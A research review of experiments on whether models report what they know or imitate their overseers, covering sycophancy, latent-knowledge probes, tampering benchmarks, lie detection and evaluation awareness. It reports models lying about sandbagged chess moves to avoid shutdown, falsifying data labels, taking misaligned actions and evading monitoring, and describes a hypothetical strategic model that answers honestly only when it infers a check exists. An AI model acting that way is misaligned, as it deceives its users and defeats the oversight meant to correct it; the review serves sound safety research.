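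The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When Canavan and colleagues instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense made even less difference. The experiment didn't reward agreement with the professor, so a person's stated opinion seems to have been unusually prominent to the model from the start. The tests covered prompting and linear probes but not weak-to-strong training, where the labels would add a reward for agreeing.

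### Users who state their opinion

Chatbot users often say what they think before they ask a question, which makes them easy overseers to predict. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, looks like a natural case of human simulation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead propose that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

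They tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the user suggested an answer that differed from the model's own, and the suggestion was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 adopted them in 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. Opus 5 was therefore less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 partly because it was less willing to change its answer, regardless of the source.

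In further tests, the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers. Models that changed their answer usually followed the source, whereas a simulator of the user would have followed the user. It also made little difference whether the models believed that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. In both conditions, though, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only factual correctness counted towards their score, which may have removed a reason to please the user.

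They also looked for a common mechanism inside two smaller open models. They found 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A second search, using only examples of models following reliable sources, found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70–85% when the original search was repeated with different samples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

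These results make it hard to treat a sycophancy rate as a rate of human simulation. A direct translator could adopt the user's answer because the user's claim changed its belief. A model that simulates a careful annotator could also trust the textbook over the user, as the annotator would.

The same ambiguity affects the experiment with the weak label in the prompt. During training, the speaker's opinion matched the label every time, so the student may have learned that this speaker was always right. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. If the student believed the speaker's opinions, it would have a PGR near zero even though it reported its own beliefs honestly.

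Sycophancy remains common, but its measured rate depends on the test. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and the upward trend since 2024 was small and not statistically significant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. The figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are therefore useful for comparing the two models, but not for estimating how often either gives in to real users.

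### How well models predict people

Most overseers don't write their answer into the question, so a human simulator would have to predict it. Models do this much better after training on the person's past answers. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) built simulators of 30 chess players from the website Lichess by training a language model on 100,000 records pooled from 100 players, then training a separate copy for each of the 30 on 1,000 of that player's own records. The simulators predicted the player's exact move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a model designed to predict human moves at a given skill level, and 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to act as the player.

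The 51% figure is more relevant to a weak-to-strong student than the 23% for prompting, because the student also trains on thousands of its supervisor's answers. The 51% includes matches with a player's good moves, so it doesn't measure how well the simulators predict *mistakes*.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that, without further training, GPT-5.4 behaved much more like people on memory tasks when its prompt contained human examples from the same task, while examples from other tasks had little effect. Without same-task examples, models tend to make different mistakes from people. In one condition, when models recalled a string of digits wrongly, 87% of their answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers.

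Scores are higher on surveys, but much of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general are like. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes AI agents built from interviews with individuals. On a large social survey, the agents predicted participants' answers 0.83 times as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Adding survey responses raised this to 0.86, but agents that knew only a person's demographics reached 0.74. On economic games the score was 0.66. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models asked to fill in personality questionnaires as a particular person often gave answers close to the population average, which can keep the average error low without capturing how that person differs from others.

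Predicting how groups of people will answer is not easy either. *SimBench* (2025) scored models on how well they predicted the spread of people's answers, with 0 for assuming that every answer was equally common and 100 for a perfect prediction. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten others scored below zero. Newer models may do better.

If a student predicts individual labellers poorly, that is only somewhat reassuring, because the student can still reproduce the misconceptions labellers share by modelling the typical labeller well.

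A more capable model is not necessarily better at predicting its supervisor. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models how difficult exam questions would be for students. Larger models' estimates were not reliably closer to the students' actual difficulties, and the models could not set aside their own knowledge to imitate a struggling student. This slightly favours the direct translator, since a model that has trouble ignoring what it knows may be more inclined to give its own answer. But the experiment relied on prompting and gave the models no examples of real student errors, whereas a training set of human labels would include the supervisor's errors.

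*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people averaged 71% on a test of everyday reasoning, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. These two models also matched people's answers less closely than some other models did. But the models were giving their own answers rather than predicting people's, so the result does not show whether they could have predicted the human mistakes if training had rewarded it.

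### Is the gap between the experiments and the human case closing?

The imitation saliency problem would shrink if researchers used human supervisors, or if small models became as easy to predict as people. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results looked similar. But Anthropic's 2026 study still used a small language model as the supervisor.

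*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a small experiment with human labels, in which the task was to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators answered about 60% of the test questions correctly, while the model reached 80% when it learned from correct labels. A method that searched for answers that were mutually consistent according to the model, without using human labels, also reached 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not draw out its full ability.

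Imitation could have caused that failure, but so could the labels. There were only 48, and they were 53.8% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also put the labels in a prompt instead of training on them, which Burns and colleagues suspect makes a model more likely to predict human text.

The gap does not appear to be closing, because training can already make models considerably better at predicting particular people, while the main weak-to-strong results still come from supervisors that may be much harder to predict. A more direct test would train copies of the same student on either human labels or a small model's labels, with both sets equal in size and accuracy. If the student repeated many more of the people's systematic mistakes than the small model's, the existing gains would be a poor guide to what human supervision can achieve.

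## What happens in tests where the overseer is wrong and the model knows better?

Friedl and colleagues proved that training might produce either reporter, but not how often it produces each. Finding that out requires experiments. An experiment that distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator must meet three conditions. First, it needs questions on which the two reporters differ, so the overseer must be wrong about them and the model right. Second, it needs evidence of what the model believes other than the answer being tested, because an honest but mistaken model could also give a wrong answer. Third, the experimenters need an answer key that the overseer doesn't have.

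If experimenters could read a model's beliefs directly, they could check whether its answer matched its belief or the overseer's opinion without using an answer key. In practice, they usually infer that a model believes something because it gives the right answer under other conditions, and they need the key to know which answer is right.

If a person wrote the answer key, a test where the overseer is wrong can rule out that the model is simulating the overseer who supplied its training labels, but not that it is simulating a better judge.

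### Christiano's proposal of 2021

Christiano proposed a test of this kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), some months before the SmartVault report. The test starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Its trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about literal meaning in a dictionary, but they can't judge tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. So they train the model on grammar and literal meaning, and then ask it about tone.

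| | Grammar | Literal meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | yes | yes | ? |

Training covers five of the six cells, and the experiment tests whether the model generalizes to the sixth. The design meets the three conditions fairly well. The model must know something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. Bilingual speakers can provide the correct answers. The trainers have only a dictionary, so they would often get the tone wrong, and so would a model that simulates them.

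Christiano preferred to use three to five categories of question instead of a thousand, because developers will have few examples to learn from in the real case. People can answer some questions quickly, some after careful thought, and some only after a thorough analysis has caught their mistakes. There are also questions they never get right. Each step is a jump to a new kind of question, and nobody can check the answers to the last kind.

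He guessed that training on two categories would not be enough to get accurate answers in the third. He thought it much more likely to work if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who can't judge the tone of a sentence can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether its author is angry or sad. Enough checks of this kind would leave only models that answer truthfully or are very good at giving false answers that sound plausible.

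One commenter on the post roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at above 80%. The commenter expected the model to do well enough on tone to impress many people, but to give plausible wrong answers more often than a model trained on tone directly. Training for plausibility would make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that each added check eliminates some ways of being wrong. Eventually only a few isolated ways of answering might be left, and the truth might be the easiest to learn. The commenter doubted that so few would be left, because a model that is coherent but often wrong could pass the same checks as an honest one, and so could a model with any error rate in between.

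Christiano gave a strong positive result perhaps a 50% chance, but he was cautious about interpreting either outcome. He didn't expect a system like GPT-3 to learn the human simulator at all, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary cause. A success might not carry over to subjects that no human knows, because pretraining text contains many people answering questions about French honestly and few bluffing about it, which would favour honest answers in the experiment. This second concern applies to nearly every later test. To avoid the problem, he suggested testing a system that plays Go or StarCraft and has never seen anyone explain the game.

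### Three tests from 2023

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that know the right answer but give a wrong one in certain contexts. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 371 + 408 = 879 and rejects the correct answer, 779.

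The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, a probe can fit the labels by tracking either the truth or what the model is about to output, because the two coincide. On many of Bob's questions, they are opposites. The training labels therefore don't determine which one the probe learns to track, and the same is true for a reporter in the SmartVault.

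The results are in AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random true item a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, or 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Recovery was 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 40% on science questions.

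Probes on the network's middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer based only on how well each probe did on questions like those it was trained on, so they didn't need to know the right answers to Bob's questions.

The evidence that these models know better is unusually strong. The researchers taught them the right answers in Alice's contexts, and a probe with access to correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap. Information about the truth was almost as easy to extract when the model was about to give Bob's answer.

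But because Alice is always right, a probe that picked up "what Alice would say" would score exactly as well as one that picked up the truth. The experiment therefore rules out a predictor of Bob, but not a simulator of a better judge. The wording of some prompts makes this a real concern. In several sets, the question is whether Bob *thinks* that, say, a city is in the northern hemisphere, so the model's "wrong" answer correctly reports Bob's opinion.

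Mallen and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector. They recorded the probes' usual outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything that departed from the pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the model's answers for Bob and Alice barely differed, which suggests that it was not simply reacting to a new name. This kind of detector needs no answer key for the hard questions, but it can't give developers the right answer, and knowledge that no human holds might look just as unusual as a false answer.

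Those models had a planted error. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) instead studied what reward models learn from good labels. They trained LLaMA models to choose the better of two responses on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs of tasks. To estimate a model's capability, they also trained it on up to 650 examples of the target task, after removing misleading cues where they could. They divided the model's accuracy on the target task after the first kind of training by its accuracy after the second, and called the result "elicitation". If a model scores 60% after training on the other task and 90% after training on the target task, its elicitation is 67%.

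Models often generalized well between very different subjects. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs chose the better answer to 84% of questions on US history, an elicitation of 87%. One possible explanation is that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

Carefully chosen examples suggest that reward models trained on ordinary instructions don't reliably favour replies that are true or that follow the instructions. One prompt is a request to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks. It includes a note that a reply in capitals would earn $100, and the models often preferred the reply in capitals. They also favoured common human misconceptions and the quick wrong answers that people give to trick puzzles. When an instruction was to give an incorrect answer, they preferred the correct one.

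Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models favour personas resembling internet text. They compared the trained reward model with a rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the pretrained model predicts better. Across all the target tasks, the reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time but was right only 66% of the time. They found only weak evidence that the model had simply learned in training that low-perplexity responses are better. They suggest that training may find whatever features were common in the pretraining data, but they have little evidence for that either. Larger models shared more of the rule's mistakes, and their accuracy on the carefully chosen examples didn't improve with scale over the range tested, from 3 to 30 billion parameters.

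A direct translator with the right belief would reject a misconception when asked about it. These models often didn't, so optimists can't assume that a model trained on checkable questions will keep reporting what it knows. The failure looks closer to the ordinary kind that Christiano expected than to simulation of an overseer, because the training labels didn't reward misconceptions or disobedience. It's also unclear whether the models had the right beliefs before training, since good performance after training on 650 examples could reflect something they learned from those examples.

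Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest pairs of tasks into a benchmark. On a scale where 0 is the untrained model's performance and 48 is everything it can do, ordinary fine-tuning scored 4. The best method, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates good responses from bad ones, scored 12 and was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. They note that a model could do well on every one of their tasks by imitating human judgments, as a human simulator would, so a method that succeeds there may fail on superhuman tasks.

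One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is a version of the SmartVault. Each item is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions, and then the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one example, the protector alters the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and always lists a diamond among its contents. The robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements look fine even though the diamond is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

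A model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is really there, using two sets of programs. The trusted set has 5,000 programs, which contain only simple actions and whose measurements are always right. The untrusted set has 20,000, of which about a tenth are fake positives, but the training data don't show which. A classifier trained on the trusted set could learn to detect the diamond or to predict whether all three measurements will look good. The second option is the counterpart of the human simulator, because the overseers see only the measurements. The two options differ on fake positives, so the score depends on how well the classifier separates those from real positives.

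Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. This is evidence that training doesn't have to produce a model that predicts the measurements. The case that the models already knew the answers is weaker here than with Alice and Bob. The models could easily learn from correct labels to detect the diamond, but as Mallen and colleagues point out, nothing in their earlier training had given them the right answers.

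The answer key for the vault is better than most because it comes from running the program rather than from anyone's judgment. Another of the four datasets consists of stories in which an AI tries to meet a profit target or fool its auditors. There, by contrast, GPT-4 labels both what the auditors would find and whether the AI really made the money, so a classifier that simulated GPT-4's labels for the money would get a perfect score.

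A detector might also succeed on these programs by using something other than the model's beliefs. Faking a good outcome requires subverting several measurements at once, and Roger and colleagues argue informally that this gives tampering a distinctive structure. A detector that recognized this structure would be useful, but it might fail on tampering that no human understands if that tampering has a different structure. Tests on programs built from 105 handwritten templates can't establish whether it does.

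### Models that withhold what they know

Researchers have since moved from errors they planted themselves to falsehoods that models already produce. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*: a planted behaviour may be confined to a small part of the model, and a method may detect it easily for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models. This objection also applies to the tests with Alice and Bob.

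One study tested Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The main experiments used two Qwen3 models. From 960 candidate questions on 12 topics, the researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the final test. The answer key had more than 1,500 facts. The researchers extracted them from responses by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, kept only those that appeared in at least 3 of 20 responses, and had another model verify them.

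The censored models seem to know the facts, because they sometimes answer correctly without any intervention, and the methods that drew out more facts used no data about the sensitive topics. For the smaller of the two models, Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses to each question. The original model's responses contained 26% of the facts. After it was trained on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its responses contained 73%.

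Two simpler methods also worked well. One fills the prompt with 16 questions and truthful answers. Much of its effect comes from simply having earlier conversation in the prompt, since unrelated chat also helped. The other drops the usual chat format and gives the model a document to continue. In the document, a censored AI evades the question, a commentator explains that a more objective AI would answer differently, and the text breaks off after "Unbiased AI:". The model then often gives the facts.

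The second method explicitly asks the model to simulate a better judge, and it produces true answers. Recovering suppressed facts is therefore strong evidence that the model knows them, but it does little to show whether a direct translator or a human simulator produced the answers. The same two methods greatly reduced censorship in three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, although no method eliminated falsehoods.

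The censored models could also judge their own answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own responses as if another model had written them, it judged whether they were false nearly as well as an uncensored model did. This resembles the human simulator in the vault, which knows the truth but doesn't use it in its answer. But nothing suggests that the developers were mistaken about Tiananmen Square. The models learned which answers their developers wanted, whereas the human simulator learns what its overseers believe.

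These methods would have less relevant pretraining text to draw on for questions that no human can answer. Pretraining text contains many accounts of the suppressed events and many frank speakers for a model to imitate, but no document states a fact that only the model has worked out. If asked to continue as an unbiased AI, the model might report its own conclusion or write what a well-informed person would say, and the censorship experiments give little indication of which.

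### Fixing a belief before applying pressure

The lack of independent evidence about beliefs is also the central difficulty in lie detection. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, deals with it the same way as the MASK benchmark. The researchers first ask a question neutrally and treat the answer as the model's belief. Then they ask again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the second answer contradicts the first, they count it as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviews the candidates with full information about the right answer.

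In one case, the model plays chess and learns that a rating above 1200 will lead to its shutdown. It picks a poor move that it avoids in neutral conditions, and when someone asks whether this was the best move available, it answers yes. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 such settings.

They then trained models from the Gemma-3 family to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. Following Christiano's proposal closely, they put half of the kinds of lie in the training set and held back the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training set but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and further training didn't raise it. Training on one form of pretended inability did help with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, so the detectors seem to have learned what each setting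 looked like. Adding more kinds of lie to the training set made no difference.

A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Models generally did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied. A model can answer that by checking the transcript against what it knows, without access to what the speaker believed. This check is useful when the model doing it knows the facts, but it gives no special insight into whether a model is reporting its beliefs.

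The labels were unreliable even though the right answers were available. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, including 46% of those in the setting where a model judges text differently if it appears to be its own. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some contradictions aren't lies. A model may be unable to tell what caused its answer, or it may change an uncertain answer because of the wording. It may even hold different beliefs while it plays a company's spokesperson.

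The neutral question has a more basic weakness as a way to tell the two reporters apart. A human simulator would answer it with what the overseer believes. If it gave the same answer under pressure, the procedure would find no contradiction and would record the overseer's mistake as the model's own belief. The method can catch a model whose answers change with the circumstances, but not one that consistently says what people think. In the cases that matter most, where no human knows the answer, neither GPT-5 nor anyone else would have facts to check the label against.

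### Elicitation without labels

If rewarding a model for matching people's labels causes the problem, one remedy is to stop using those labels. An early method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in a model's activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that are close to zero or one and add up to one. A related method uses the direction along which the difference between the activations for a statement and its negation varies most. Mallen and colleagues tested both methods on their quirky models.

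When the search used only Alice's easy questions, each method recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Such methods are attractive because they can also use unlabelled questions, but when the search covered everyone's questions, recovery fell to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the other method. Varied phrasing could be just as damaging. With a mixture of prompt styles, contrast-consistent search on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero. Contrast-consistent search also did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on Clymer and colleagues' benchmark.

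The methods still relied on correct labels, because they find a direction but not which end of it means "true", and the researchers used the labels to decide. Choosing the better end was enough for some probes with completely random weights to score well.

More encouragingly, among probes that found a direction on Alice's questions, those trained without labels rarely switched to tracking the model's output on Bob's questions, while those trained with labels sometimes did. Mallen and colleagues think label-free methods are valuable because of this bias against switching, not because they can use unlabelled data.

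In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a search for mutually consistent answers was far more accurate than human annotators at identifying which blog posts men had written. Of these results, this comes closest to a model answering from knowledge that its overseers lack. A model simulating the annotators would presumably have scored about as well as they did. It is also less plausible than usual that the model was simulating a better judge, because it isn't obvious that anyone in the pretraining data is good at this task. More likely, the model had learned statistical differences between men's and women's writing and used those to answer. Still, this was one small task, and the search didn't reward agreement with the annotators, so the result only shows what a model does when it has no incentive to simulate them.

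Canavan and colleagues added remarks about a professor's opinion, which made most methods less accurate. A method without labels has to find the truth among all the consistent features that a model represents, and on any question that people have opinions about, one of those features may be what people think. The risk of finding that feature instead of the truth is greatest when an overseer's view is prominent and wrong.

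### Answer keys that don't come from a judge

All these tests were scored against right answers that didn't have to come from a person's own knowledge. Running the program shows whether the diamond is in the vault, and a record of who wrote a blog post shows the author's sex. The tests can therefore use questions that people answer badly, which weakens the case that a successful model is simulating some better judge.

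Clymer and colleagues suggest going further by using next-word prediction, a task at which language models already outperform people. One could train a student on people's guesses and see whether it ends up giving their guesses or its own. The text shows the correct answer, and the model's predictions before this training are independent evidence of what it believed. The test would meet all three conditions in an area where no human judge is good enough to be worth simulating. But pretraining taught the model to do exactly this task, so a student that kept giving its own predictions might only be continuing to do what it learned there. It might still answer a question about a diamond by predicting what people would say.

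## Does the evidence hold for a model that chooses its answers strategically?

The direct translator and the human simulator each follow a fixed rule, whatever the consequences of their answers. A third kind of model would have aims of its own and would give either the honest answer or the one the overseer expects, whichever served those aims. Its choice would depend on whether it thought people were training it, testing it or relying on it.

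Suppose a model of this kind runs the SmartVault and stands to gain if the diamond disappears. During training it answers correctly, because training would change it if it gave wrong answers. Researchers then stage a theft in which an actor leaves a fake on the pedestal. The model infers from the staging that the researchers know the answer, so it tells them the diamond is gone. Months later a real robber leaves a fake, and the model tells the owners the diamond is safe.

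| | Direct translator | Human simulator | Strategic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the camera shows the theft | gone | gone | gone |
| Test: there is a fake, and the model thinks the researchers know | gone | safe | gone |
| Use: there is a fake, and the model thinks nobody can check | gone | safe | safe |

The staged theft exposes the human simulator but not the strategic model. Tests with quirky models or vault programs have the same weakness. Each needs an answer key, and a model may be able to tell that a question has one. For example, anyone can run a short Python program to see whether the diamond is still in the list. A model that was honest only when somebody could check its answer would pass these tests.

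### The same score as a direct translator

A strategic model could choose any PGR that its knowledge allows. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, the supervisor matches the answer key on 700, the strong ceiling on 920 and the direct translator on 845, which gives the translator a PGR of 0.66. A strategic model that answered honestly throughout the test would give the same answers as the translator and get the same PGR. To look less capable, it could repeat 75 of the supervisor's mistakes that it knew how to correct, which would lower its matches to 770 and its PGR to 0.32. Copying all of the supervisor's answers would give a PGR of 0, and adding deliberate errors could make it negative.

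The strong ceiling could be misleading too, since it comes from the same strong model. If that model deliberately underperformed after training on correct labels and matched the answer key on only 845 questions, the student's PGR would rise from 0.66 to 1 without any change in the student's answers.

Holding back in this way would be difficult because supervised training pushes the model towards each label. When the labels are correct, wrong answers incur a loss, and training changes the model to reduce it. To lower the ceiling, the model would have to answer well in training and badly in the test, even though the questions in both usually come from the same dataset.

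A strategic model trained on a weak supervisor's labels best protects itself from change by giving its best guess at each label. Where it can't predict the supervisor's mistakes, that guess is usually the right answer, so the model would outperform its supervisor for the same reason an ordinary student model might.

### An assumption about base models

Burns and colleagues explicitly set this possibility aside in their plan. In an appendix on how weak-to-strong training could help align superhuman AI, they list the plan's assumptions, beginning with "no deceptive alignment in base models". A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, and a base model is one that has only been pretrained.

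Burns and colleagues assume that a base model can be highly intelligent without having long-term goals, and so will have no reason to deceive anyone. Weak labels would draw out the abilities of this safe model, and developers would use those abilities to build an aligned model that might pursue goals. Burns and colleagues don't think these assumptions necessarily hold by default. They want researchers to test the assumptions, try to make them true, or prepare for the consequences if they are false. PGR can't test them, because a deceptive model could get the same score as an honest one.

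### Learned optimization

Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide the problem of latent knowledge into two difficulties. The first, ontology identification, is matching the model's concepts to human ones. The second, learned optimization, covers models that search for ways to reach a goal or that train further models. Most of their report is about ontology identification. They regard the two difficulties as loose families of counterexamples with no precise boundary, and they are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other, because it could miss an important difficulty that falls between them.

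Christiano began with a case much like the strategic model, in which training produces a competent agent that acts to bring about consequences it wants. One response was imitative generalization, in which people adopt the agent's picture of the world. But that picture might contain nothing they recognize, and this risk led Christiano to ontology identification.

A method that solved ontology identification might still fail on a model that trains other models. Suppose the vault's predictor, while running, trains a small model to simulate how certain objects collide. The small model now has latent knowledge, and the predictor needs an inner reporter to extract it. The developers may have found a way to train honest reporters, but nothing pushes the predictor to use their method if ordinary training gives an equally low loss. The inner reporter might then give the answers a person would give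 about the collisions. Christiano and colleagues call the result a "meta-human-simulator".

They also discuss a model that reasons about how to achieve a low loss. If it is powerful enough, it probably knows whether a given question could have appeared in its training data. It might answer well if the question could have appeared there and very differently if not, which is the behaviour in the bottom row of the table.

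They did not know whether ontology identification accounted for 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. Learned optimization might be straightforward once ontology identification was solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty. They set learned optimization aside because they thought its solution would build on the solution to the simpler case, though they had only preliminary ideas about how.

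### Students that fail where the supervisor can't notice

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a weak-to-strong experiment to test whether a strong student would behave well on subjects its supervisor understood and badly on subjects the supervisor didn't. They call this strategic behaviour weak-to-strong deception.

The main task was to pick the more harmless of two replies. The supervisors were GPT-2 models, and the students were larger GPT-2 models and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Later experiments added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion. The researchers used 4,000 examples to train models on correct labels, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. They trained each student in three ways:

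- on the supervisor's labels alone
- on those labels, with an added reward for choosing the harmful reply whenever the student already leaned towards it
- on those labels and 4,000 further comparisons that favoured *helpful* replies, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness

Adding a conflicting target makes the student lose some answers it would otherwise have got right. The deception score measures how many of these losses fall where the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor doesn't:

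deception score = lost answers that only the strong model knew / all lost answers

If the student loses 200 answers and 80 of them are of this kind, its score is 0.4. A model counts as knowing an answer if it gives the correct choice a probability of at least 0.75. For the strong model, this probability comes from a copy trained on correct labels, not from the student.

In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.5. They generally rose as the capability gap between supervisor and student widened, and were highest with the smallest supervisor. The pattern held for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85, although the researchers ran each experiment only once. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students can identify what their supervisor doesn't know and give up performance in those areas first.

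A deception score above zero is weak evidence that a model chooses its answers strategically. Even if the losses fell at random, some would land in the area that only the strong student knows, and this area grows as the student gets stronger. The researchers checked for this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor. The deception score grew faster than the area, so the area's growth doesn't fully explain the trend.

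However, strategy isn't the simplest explanation. Where the supervisor doesn't know the answer, its labels are uncertain or wrong, so training gives the student little support for the right answer. A conflicting training target should change these poorly supported answers first. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation well. When a user asks how to steal electricity, the supervisor gives the harmless reply a probability of 0.43, while the strong model trained on correct labels gives it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels alone gives it 0.53, which is barely right and well below the threshold for knowing. Adding the helpfulness data lowers this to 0.30, which is enough to change the answer.

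Yang and colleagues also tried removing every label on which the supervisor gave the correct answer a probability below 0.75. The deception scores didn't fall, even though the students were no longer trained on their supervisor's mistakes. The researchers think students might infer the gaps in the supervisor's knowledge from which examples it provides. But removing those labels also removes the students' harmlessness training on questions that are hard for the supervisor, which leaves even less to counteract the helpfulness data.

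Scores fell when a model of intermediate strength learned from the supervisor and then taught the student. This result doesn't show whether the student was answering strategically, because a better teacher gives a strategic student fewer chances to misbehave and also gives an ordinary student better labels.

Yang and colleagues also looked for spontaneous deception by comparing students trained only on weak labels with models trained on correct labels. The stronger the student, the larger the share of its losses that fell in the area covered only by the strong model's knowledge. They acknowledge that this may be because a larger share of the wrong labels also falls there when the student is stronger.

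Weak or missing support for the right answer on questions the supervisor finds hard therefore seems enough to explain these results, with or without a conflicting target. The effect appeared even in students from the GPT-2 family, which are unlikely to have reasoned about who was supervising them. The experiment also never varied whether a student had reason to expect its answers to be checked, which should change a strategic model's answers. The result is still a reason to be cautious about accuracy, because some students outperformed their supervisor despite the conflicting target while losing correct answers on questions where the supervisor couldn't have noticed.

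### Can current models recognize a test?

A strategic model would need to tell a test from real use, and the system cards that developers publish with new models show that recent models' reasoning often addresses whether they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage. At one of its highest reasoning-effort settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%.

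This makes apparent improvements in honesty hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tasks, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra may be far more honest, but Apollo thinks such low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often recognized the evaluation and there was little time for testing.

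Anthropic's models show the same tendency. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model expressed awareness of evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading. For Claude Mythos Preview, an online overview of the system card reports evaluation awareness in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit.

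Models seem less likely to suspect a test when it is realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had the models continue them with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the original work, which was not a test, the rate was 0.76%.

Astra took seriously misaligned actions in 34 of the simulated tasks, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was about 57%, so the awareness Astra expressed of being evaluated doesn't explain its better behaviour. Astra may still have suspected an evaluation without writing it down, and OpenAI reports that it can sometimes evade monitoring when told to.

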